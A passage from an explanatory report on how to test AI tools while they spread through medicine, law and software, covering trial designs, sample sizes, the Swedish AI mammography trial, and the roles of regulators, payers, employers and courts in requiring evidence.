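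David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, made a similar argument about control in 1980. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time people see the need, change has become expensive and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that people have by then organised their work around the technology, and some have an interest in keeping it.

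Researchers can do some safety testing during a rollout, because people rarely all get a new tool on the same day. If chance decides who gets it first, those still waiting form a fair comparison group.

### Drawing lots for licences

Suppose a law firm buys 100 licences for a drafting tool and 200 lawyers ask for one. If managers give the licences to the keenest lawyers, a later comparison of users with non-users will partly compare keen lawyers with less keen ones. If the firm draws lots instead, the two groups will be equally keen on average. After three months, the firm can compare how many corrections partners made to each group's drafts. The lottery leaves no more lawyers without a licence, because the firm bought only 100.

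The UCLA trial of AI scribes assigned access at random in much the same way. Because small groups can differ by chance, the researchers used a randomisation method that kept the three groups similar in burnout, time spent on notes and clinic days per week, according to *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*.

The researchers compared doctors by which scribe they had been offered, whether or not they used it. Doctors who were offered Nabla used it in only 29.5 percent of visits, probably the ones they thought it suited, so comparing visits with and without the scribe would have been unfair. Their average time per note, across all their notes, fell by 9.5 percent relative to the control group. If Nabla affected only the notes it drafted, it saved about a third of the time on those notes, though this estimate is very uncertain.

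Choosing at random which individuals get a tool works badly if they affect each other's work. When an engineer gets a coding agent, her colleagues may have more code to review. If those colleagues are the comparison group, the extra reviewing slows them down and makes the agent look better than it is. A software company should therefore choose whole teams at random.

### Starting in random order

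In a *stepped-wedge trial*, everyone eventually gets the tool, in random order. The University of Wisconsin's health system tested an AI scribe from Abridge this way. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) report that 66 clinicians joined in three randomly assigned waves of 22, 21 and 23.

The table shows a 24-week schedule of this kind, with a new wave starting every six weeks. The figures are made up and show minutes a day spent on notes. They assume that the scribe saves 10 minutes and that a simpler note template, which everyone gets in week 7, saves another 6.

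| | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 7–12 | Weeks 13–18 | Weeks 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 60, no scribe | 44, scribe | 44, scribe | 44, scribe |
| Wave 2 | 60, no scribe | 54, no scribe | 44, scribe | 44, scribe |
| Wave 3 | 60, no scribe | 54, no scribe | 54, no scribe | 44, scribe |

Wave 1's time falls by 16 minutes when it gets the scribe, but 6 of those minutes are due to the template. In weeks 7–12, wave 1 has the scribe and the other two waves don't, and the difference between them is the correct 10 minutes. Weeks 13–18 allow a second comparison, of waves 1 and 2 with wave 3. The first six weeks show whether the waves differed to begin with. Researchers normally use all the cells at once by fitting a model such as

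minutes = clinician's usual level + effect of the period + effect of the scribe

In the real trial, the scribe saved about 20 minutes of note-writing per eight-hour day, once the researchers had removed some implausible records. Burnout fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, according to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points with a p-value of 0.04, which would usually count as statistically significant. But it missed the stricter limit of 0.025 that the researchers had set for each of their two main outcomes, because testing two outcomes raises the chance of a false positive.

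The design has a serious weakness for safety. Once the last wave starts, every group has the tool and there is no one left to compare them with, so the trial can't reveal a harm that takes a year to appear. The hospital has also planned to give everyone the tool before it knows the result. It should decide in advance what result would make it cancel the last wave.

### Switching a feature on for some users

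Software makes random assignment easy. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, all the clinicians used the same record system, which turned the AI on or off depending on who logged in. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that running the model cost about four cents per patient.

The raw treatment failure rates were 2.2 percent with the AI tool and 2.0 percent without it. But after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool. The 95 percent interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the difference could still be due to chance.

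The estimate probably changed direction because the clinics had different mixes of the two groups. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the AI and 401 saw one without it, while at another, 90 saw a clinician with the AI and 585 saw one without it. If patients at the first clinic were more likely to do badly anyway, the raw rates made the AI look worse than it was. Randomizing separately within each clinic would have prevented much of this imbalance.

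Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings from the trial and judged about 92 percent of the advice safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5 percent of cases.

A company can also randomise versions of a product. When OpenEvidence releases a new model, it could give the model to a random half of its users for a month and have physicians check a sample of answers from both versions. No doctor would lose access to the tool. But the comparison would only show which version is better, and both could be worse than no chatbot at all.

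In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) compared care plans from before and after AI feedback for the same patients. Health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a plan, received feedback from an AI model and could then revise the plan. Physicians who examined and treated the same patients assessed the plans without knowing which came after the feedback. Differences between patients can't distort this comparison, so the study needs fewer patients. But each patient receives only one course of treatment, so the design can't show which plan would have led to a better recovery.

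### Testing in stages

Surgeons have a model for spreading these tests over a technology's life. The IDEAL framework, which a group of surgeons and researchers published in *The Lancet* in 2009, takes its name from its five stages: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. A hospital could adapt it to a chatbot that recommends drug doses:

| Stage | New operation | Chatbot for drug doses |
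|---|---|---|
| Idea | A surgeon tries it on a few patients | Researchers run it on old cases |
| Development | A few surgeons refine it and report every case | It runs on live cases, but nobody sees its answers |
| Exploration | More surgeons use it and agree on what to measure | Volunteers in a few clinics use it and log its errors |
| Assessment | Randomised trial | Lottery or stepped-wedge rollout |
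| Long-term study | A registry follows patients | A registry records each version, its use and the results |

Google's mammography AI went through something like the first two stages in Britain. Researchers ran it on 115,973 old mammograms, then on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the new cases differed enough from the old ones that the system needed a new threshold for flagging a scan. If the researchers had gone straight to a trial, they would have used a badly adjusted tool in patients' care.

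A *registry* is a continuing record of everyone who receives a treatment and what happens to them. It has no randomised comparison group, but it can reveal problems too rare or slow to appear in a trial. Registries of hip replacements helped show that one metal-on-metal model failed unusually often, and its maker recalled it in 2010.

The later stages are easy to postpone once a tool is in use. Since 2022, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service, has recommended some promising products on condition that their makers collect more evidence, usually over three years. By May 2025 it had published 21 of these early assessments, and evidence collection was not complete for any of them, though few of the three-year periods could have ended by then. Lovell and colleagues also worry that the scheme sets no quality standards for the data,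 and that companies face no clear penalty for collecting poor data beyond a greater risk of rejection later.

### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a chatbot reduces the share of treatment plans with a serious error from 5 to 4 percent. It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting such a fall, and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, the number of cases it needs in each group is

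n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the 80 and 5 percent standards. The answer is 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0384) / 0.0001, or about 6,700.

If the hospital assigns the chatbot to doctors instead of to individual cases, it needs more cases, because those of one doctor tend to resemble each other. It has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of cases per doctor and ρ measures how alike they are. With 100 cases per doctor and a ρ of 0.01, the number roughly doubles to 13,400 per group, or 27,000 in total. At the rate OpenEvidence reported in April 2026, doctors use its chatbot in that many consultations every 45 minutes.

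There are plenty of cases, but someone has to find out what happened in each of them. If a physician needs ten minutes to check a treatment plan against the patient's record, checking 27,000 plans would take 4,500 hours and cost about $1.35 million at $300 an hour. A company with OpenEvidence's revenue could afford that, but a small hospital couldn't.

Following patients takes even more work. The Kenyan researchers telephoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit, and two physicians reviewed each possible treatment failure. Deaths and hospital admissions matter most but were so rare that a trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that researchers can more easily trace a change in notes or treatment plans to the AI, but that a change in deaths means more to patients.

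Researchers also need cooperation from the company, which has the questions users ask the tool and the answers it gives, and from the hospital, which has the patients' records. Neither has to share this data unless a regulator, payer or employer insists.

The number of cases also rises as a tool spreads, because doctors in the comparison group can use a free chatbot on their own phones. Suppose the chatbot really does cut errors from 5 to 4 percent, and everyone in the AI group uses it:

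| Comparison group already using the chatbot | Its error rate | Cases needed per group, before clustering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 6,700 |
| 30% | 4.7% | 13,300 |
| 70% | 4.3% | 69,400 |

A hospital that waits to test the chatbot until most of its doctors use it needs about ten times as many cases to answer the same question. Low use in the AI group also increases the number of cases needed, which is a reason to train people before the trial starts.

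### The Swedish mammography trial

The best example of a large trial run while medical AI was being introduced comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers. The groups had 53,043 and 52,872 women, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists spot possible cancers.

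The researchers checked early on that the AI wasn't causing radiologists to miss cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports interim results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, and 1.5 percent of women in each group had a false alarm. AI also cut the reading workload by 44 percent.

They then had to wait for *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Some grow quickly after a clear scan, but radiologists could have caught others. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results:

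| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who got an all-clear | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

Interval cancers were 12 percent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed mainly to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent. It did so narrowly, with a 95 percent confidence interval running from a 35 percent decrease to an 18 percent increase.

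Finding more cancers at screening doesn't necessarily save lives, because some would never have harmed the woman. This is less of a worry in this trial because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The trial has not shown whether fewer women die. It also compared AI with two readers, so its results may not apply in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each scan. Older computer-aided detection became routine there without a trial like this.

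The Swedish researchers had some advantages that people testing a chatbot would lack. The screening programme invites women on a regular schedule, the software does one job, and everyone agrees that a missed cancer is a bad result. Agweyu and colleagues say it is still unclear what a trial should measure when a general-purpose tool can affect almost any illness.

### Objections to trials during a rollout

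The final Swedish results came out more than three years after the last woman joined, and by then the software used in the trial, version 1.7 of a program called Transpara, was out of date. But researchers can test a new version on stored scans without repeating the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1 percent for version 1.7. Both versions gave their highest score to about 45 percent of interval cancers. Version 2.1 therefore seems at least as good at spotting cancers, though stored scans can't show whether radiologists would rely on it too much.

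Another answer is a *tracker trial*, which starts early and lets new versions join as they appear. The researchers record which version each patient received and allow for the changes when they analyse the results. Cook (2009), in *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis*, found that nobody had run a complete tracker trial in surgery. Such a trial should be easier with software, if the company reports its updates. In Wisconsin, Abridge could change the scribe without notice, so every two weeks the researchers looked for sudden shifts in use and note-writing time.

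People who already depend on a tool may refuse to give it up, as METR found when it looked for developers willing to work without AI. Nearly all of the ten Wisconsin clinicians interviewed said they would be disappointed or consider leaving if they lost their AI scribe. A stepped-wedge trial avoids some of this resistance because nobody has to give up a tool and the last group knows when it will get one. Researchers can also follow people who refuse randomisation to see how they differ from those who agree, though Cook notes that the extra cost has limited this approach.

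Asking patients for consent takes time, but it does not have to ruin a trial. In a trial in Kenya, only 322 of about 10,900 eligible patients declined. One shortcut is to randomise patients first and ask for consent only from those who will get the new treatment, but most people consider this unethical, according to Cook. Law firms may find consent harder to get, since some clients forbid AI on their work. A trial could leave those clients out, but its results might not apply to them.

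The hardest objection to a trial is that it withholds a tool that may be helping people. If the tool is clearly working, researchers can stop the trial early. *Democratising clinical trials research to strengthen primary health care* points out that a trial with a fixed size can go on recruiting long after the answer is clear. But checking the results often makes a false positive more likely. If researchers check five times and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, a tool with no effect has about a 14 percent chance of seeming to make a difference, so they must set a stricter threshold for each check.

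The hospital in the earlier example would withhold its chatbot in 13,400 cases. If the chatbot lowers the rate of serious errors from 5 to 4 percent, withholding it would result in about 134 errors that it would have prevented. If the chatbot raises the rate from 5 to 6 percent, withholding it would prevent about 134 errors. Across OpenEvidence's 27 million monthly consultations, a difference of one percentage point would mean 270,000 errors a month.

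## Who can require evidence: regulators, payers, employers and courts

Several bodies can make companies and hospitals produce evidence, but at different points in a tool's spread:

| Who | What it can demand | When it acts | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Tests and reports of harm | Before sale, if the tool counts as a medical device | Exempt software |
| Payer | Data in return for payment | When someone bills for the tool | Free tools |
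| Hospital or law firm | Local tests, records of use, contract terms | Before purchase and at renewal | Tools on staff members' own phones |
| Court or professional body | Checking, penalties, compensation | After a bad filing or an injury | Mistakes that nobody disputes |
| Software customer | Security tests and warranties | When it signs a contract | Flaws that appear later |

### Where the FDA draws the line

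Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains that the FDA's definition of a medical device covers any software intended for diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four conditions for exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms and published studies, and it must be intended to support or give recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

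The agency relaxed its reading of these conditions in January 2026. It had previously expected exempt software to offer a list of options. Now, if only one option is clinically appropriate, it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends just that one. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, the FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) give examples from both sides of the line:

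| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still regulates it as a device |
|---|---|
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the image itself |
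| Recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain | Recommends one for back pain after an injury |

Whether a tool is exempt from FDA regulation depends on the kind of data it uses and the urgency of the decision, not on its error rate. The FDA recommends that makers of exempt software describe their validation results to users, but its guidance isn't binding.

OpenEvidence seems to meet the fourth condition, since a doctor can open the papers it cites. But a doctor with a patient waiting may not open them, and emergency physicians use the chatbot too. The law depends more on what the maker intends the software for than on how doctors use it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained how it will regulate chatbots for clinicians. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like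 output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) found that two popular general-purpose AI models readily gave the kind of advice that would make them medical devices, though the FDA had authorised neither for that purpose.

The FDA treats urgent decisions differently because of *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that the agency cites only a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute to support this concern. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues provided better evidence by having 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. Very experienced radiologists classified 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. The radiologists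 were not in an emergency, so doctors may fail to check a suggestion even when they have time.

Lawyers and researchers disagree about how much the FDA's January guidance changed. In *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) expect many AI tools to reach clinics without the FDA approval they would probably have needed before. Covington sees no fundamental deregulation. The chatbot OpenEvidence was already in wide use by January, so the guidance can't explain how it spread.

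Even a tool that counts as a device may lack outcome evidence. By the end of 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,450 AI devices, but randomised trials supported fewer than 2 percent of those it had cleared, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). Makers can usually get clearance by showing that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

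In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the agency's proposal to rank these devices on two scales: how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Makers would first run benchmarks, then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, for example by running the tool on live cases without showing anyone its answers. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device makers, writes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

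FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, but it states that it is neither policy nor draft guidance. Any rules that follow from it would apply only to devices, so they would not cover a chatbot that qualifies for the exemption.

### Europe and Britain

European law has no equivalent of the American exemption. Software that gives doctors information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally counts as at least a medium-risk device, so an independent body has to review the maker's evidence and certify the product before it goes on sale. A certified product meets a standard but may not be the best tool available to doctors. Prof. Valmed is certified, yet raters in the breast cancer comparison preferred a general chatbot. The EU's AI Act will add further duties for such devices, but these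 don't apply yet.

How regulators treat AI scribes depends on whether they define them as medical devices. The FDA has signalled that it regards some software for clinical notes as administrative support. In 2025 England's health service told hospitals that scribes which use generative AI to summarise a visit must be registered as medical devices. But makers can register a device in the lowest-risk class on their own declaration, so this rule may not lead to a trial.

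Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), runs the AI Airlock, a scheme in which it works with companies to find where current rules fit AI badly. The MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) reports that the second phase, which ended in March 2026, covered seven technologies, including AI note-taking. The scheme mainly produces knowledge about regulation, and at seven products a year it can't check every AI tool doctors use.

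NICE's early assessments cover more products. According to NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments*, its advisers decide whether the health service can manage a product's risks while the missing evidence is collected. NICE usually decides that it can. *Learning While Using* counts eleven assessments that together recommended 41 technologies for use while evidence was collected, and one, of AI for heart scans, that recommended none.

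An earlier review, *Health Technologies Using Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that NICE is stricter, because 10 of the 16 NICE documents it examined restricted AI to research. But the two reviews cover different sets of products, and the earlier one includes older kinds of assessment. *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies* (2026) reports that the most common essential gap is evidence of effectiveness. NICE can identify that gap before a product spreads, an advantage over the American system. But Lovell and colleagues warned that companies face few consequences if they fill it badly.

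### Payment in return for data

An insurer can refuse to pay for a treatment unless the patient joins a study. Medicare did this with an operation for emphysema in which surgeons remove the most damaged parts of the lungs. The operation spread quickly in the mid-1990s. Medicare's records then showed many more deaths than surgeons had reported, so Medicare stopped paying for the operation in 1996 and later paid only for patients in a randomised trial.

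The trial enrolled 1,218 people. In 2001 the researchers warned that among patients with the worst lungs, 16 percent had died within 30 days of surgery, compared with none of those who got medical treatment. The final results, in 2003, showed no overall difference in survival. But among patients whose damage was mainly in the upper lungs and who could exercise very little, those who had surgery died at about half the rate of those who didn't. Medicare agreed to pay for surgery for the groups likely to benefit, and surgeons have done few of the operations since.

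Medicare succeeded where insurers had failed with the bone-marrow transplants, because most older patients could afford the operation only by joining the trial. But the trial took seven years, and some people who would have benefited from the operation went without it.

Collecting data without a comparison group is easier but reveals less. From 2005, Medicare covered implanted defibrillators for more patients, on condition that hospitals entered them in a registry. Researchers used the registry to show that more than a fifth of about 112,000 implants fell outside the guidelines, but they couldn't tell from it how long the patients would have lived without the device.

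The federal government is now trying something similar with digital tools. Under a Medicare programme called ACCESS, announced in December 2025, providers who use technology to manage conditions such as high blood pressure get full payment only if enough patients reach set targets. In a linked pilot, the FDA can hold off enforcing some device rules while makers collect data on how patients do. This approach could work for a tool with one measurable purpose, but Medicare can't use payment to require evidence about a free chatbot, because nobody bills Medicare for it.

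### What a hospital or law firm can insist on

An employer can test a tool on its own cases. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 38,455 hospital stays. Hundreds of American hospitals already used the system. It missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, although it raised an alarm for 18 percent of all patients. It scored 0.63 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Epic later overhauled the system.

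Any of those hospitals could have run this check before switching the system on, because it needed only old records. In a 2023 survey, only 61 percent of the American hospitals that used predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients. Small hospitals often lack the staff to run such tests, so they would gain most if larger hospitals published their results.

Hospitals can also learn from a supplier's own tests. A 2023 federal rule required suppliers of certified records software to disclose how they had built and tested their predictive tools. The health department has since proposed dropping that requirement, and The Regulatory Review argues that the department misunderstands what such rules are for.

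A buyer has the most bargaining power just before it signs a contract. A hospital could ask for advance notice of model changes (which the Wisconsin researchers lacked), access to usage records, and the right to publish its test results. A law firm could ask for the same terms, and one-year contracts would let it ask again at each renewal.

None of this covers a tool that staff use on their own. If an employer bans a chatbot, staff may go on using it in secret and stop reporting its mistakes. Offering an approved tool that is just as convenient probably works better, since the employer can then check a sample of its answers.

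### Courts and professional duties

American lawyers must make a reasonable inquiry before filing anything in federal court. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case of the invented citations, the judge saw nothing inherently improper in using AI. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 because the lawyers had not checked the cases and had stood by them after the court asked questions.

Penalties have grown since then. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to the state bar, reasoning that fines and embarrassment had not been enough to deter others. A month earlier, a senior English court warned that lawyers who cite invented cases could face contempt proceedings.

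A small fine gives a purely self-interested lawyer little reason to check. Suppose that checking a brief costs C in working time, that an unchecked brief has a probability q of containing an invented case that the court notices, and that the penalty is L. Checking pays only if

qL > C

If checking AI output costs a lawyer $800 and skipping the check carries a 2 percent chance of a loss, checking saves money only if that loss would exceed $40,000. A $5,000 fine is far too small, though losing clients or a licence could easily cost more than $40,000. If better tools reduce the chance to 0.2 percent, the loss has to exceed $400,000. Lawyers may therefore check less as their tools improve, and miss the subtler errors that remain.

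It is unclear whether sanctions or better tools caused the fall in new cases during 2026. Damien Charlotin, who keeps the count, mostly credits the tools. Two pieces of evidence support him. New cases kept rising for more than two years while courts were punishing lawyers, and in the trial with law students, a legal database kept invented sources rare without any threat of a fine. But cases could have risen even faster without sanctions, and fear of them may have persuaded firms to buy the better tools.

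Researchers could learn more by comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves. Only lawyers can lose a licence, so if sanctions matter, the number of cases relative to AI use should have fallen faster among lawyers. This comparison requires good figures for how much each group uses AI, which nobody has.

Courts usually require lawyers to check their filings and don't ask how accurate an AI tool is. The American Bar Association came closer to asking for evidence in its July 2024 advice on generative AI, which said that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. For instance, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not need to reread every contract it summarises. That gives firms a reason to run tests and keep the results. States license lawyers, so the advice isn't binding, but state bars often follow it.

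Doctors' duties are less settled. A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor gave worse care than a competent colleague would have. That standard depends partly on custom, so the spread of a tool can change it. If nearly every doctor consults a chatbot, a doctor who doesn't may have to explain why, even if nobody has shown that consulting one helps patients.

Courts have pushed people towards new technology before. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade may lag in adopting new devices. The value of a chatbot's advice is harder to establish than that of a forecast, which was obvious.

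Juries may also favour doctors who give standard care. Kevin Tobia and colleagues (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had received advice from an AI and whose patient was then harmed. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for following advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Rejecting advice to give unusual care did not similarly improve their judgment of the doctor. Real jurors hear much more evidence, but a doctor who wants to avoid a lawsuit has some reason to use AI mainly to confirm what she would do anyway.

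*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors have urged the FDA to hold companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that companies are best placed to evaluate them. The EU is also moving toward holding companies more responsible. Its new product liability law, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. A lawsuit can therefore reveal a company's unpublished test results, but only after someone has been hurt and has found out why.

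### Software without a licensing body

Most software engineers don't need a licence, so no professional body can discipline them for careless use of AI. American states offered an engineering exam in software from 2013 to 2019, but only 81 people took it. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computing professionals, opposed licensing because it thought that the field lacked settled knowledge to test and that a licence would falsely reassure the public. Employers are usually liable for their engineers' work. Regulators do examine the product when software is used in aircraft or medical devices.

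Engineers rely mainly on each other to check their work. In code review, a colleague reads a change before it goes into the product, a check that few doctors or lawyers can count on for every decision. But reviews took longer once firms adopted AI agents, and tired reviewers miss more mistakes.

After a serious failure, many companies write a report on the cause. They could also record in it whether AI wrote the faulty code change, and with which tool. If 3 in 1,000 AI-written changes caused a failure, compared with 2 in 1,000 other changes of similar difficulty, the company would have evidence about outcomes, mostly from records it already keeps.

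Large customers can demand independent security tests, prompt notice of a breach and compensation. Small customers usually accept the supplier's standard terms, which tend to limit what it owes them. Regulators have begun to give small customers some protection. Since September 2026, companies that sell software in the EU have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, whether or not AI wrote the code. The first warning is due within 24 hours.

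### Reporting mistakes and spreading the warning

Pooled reports can reveal a harm too rare for any one user to notice. If there were 2,700 serious harms a month across OpenEvidence's users (an invented figure), and doctors recognised one in ten and reported one in twenty of those they recognised, a central office would still get about 13 reports a month. If several described the same wrong dose, a pharmacist could spot the pattern.

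American device makers have to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA. A company whose chatbot isn't a device has no such duty, and a doctor who finds a bad answer may tell only the company. Goodman and Morgan point out that independent researchers depend on companies' willingness to share data.

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for pilots to report their own mistakes, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. A similar scheme for AI could help with the stigma that keeps professionals quiet. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, recommended in 2025 that hospitals report AI safety events confidentially, but it left this voluntary. Reports can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many mistakes go unreported, and publicity can cause a surge in reports.

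Someone then has to warn users. A company can correct its software more easily than it can correct a user's habit, such as trusting the chatbot outside one's own specialty. In trials of medical guidelines, opinion leaders changed how their colleagues practiced, so a hospital could ask the pharmacist everyone consults to present each month's confirmed errors. This would work badly if the company were paying the pharmacist.

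### Evidence first, monitoring, or speed

People who want evidence before use can point to the transplants, which became hard to test once they were common, and to the mammogram software, which clinics kept using after bad results. Weissman and colleagues think their findings suggest a need for regulation if hospitals formally deploy such models. But small companies may not be able to afford the trials, and doctors may use a general chatbot in the meantime.

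Others would allow use with monitoring, as NICE does and as the FDA is considering. Software changes too often for one trial to be enough, and some problems appear only in real clinics. But monitoring protects patients only if someone examines the data and can withdraw the tool.

A third group thinks delay does more harm than error. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) reports that primary care is in short supply where over 40 million rural Americans live, and argues that AI could give small clinics specialist support. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients, though the Chamber's members include companies that make such tools. Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb made a related case against the agency's stricter 2022 guidance in AEI's *New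 FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*. The slow acceptance of clot-dissolving drugs shows that delay can do great harm, but trials already supported those drugs, so the delay came from ignoring evidence rather than waiting for it.

Much of the disagreement is about what patients would get without the AI tool, and that varies with the task. Looking up a paper carries little risk, but software that acts without a doctor needs much more evidence. In January 2026 Utah began letting a company called Doctronic renew some prescriptions by AI, with doctors reviewing the first 250 in each class of drug. If they find no serious errors in 250 renewals, then by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, or 12 serious errors in every 1,000 renewals. The state would therefore need to keep checking samples long after the first 250.
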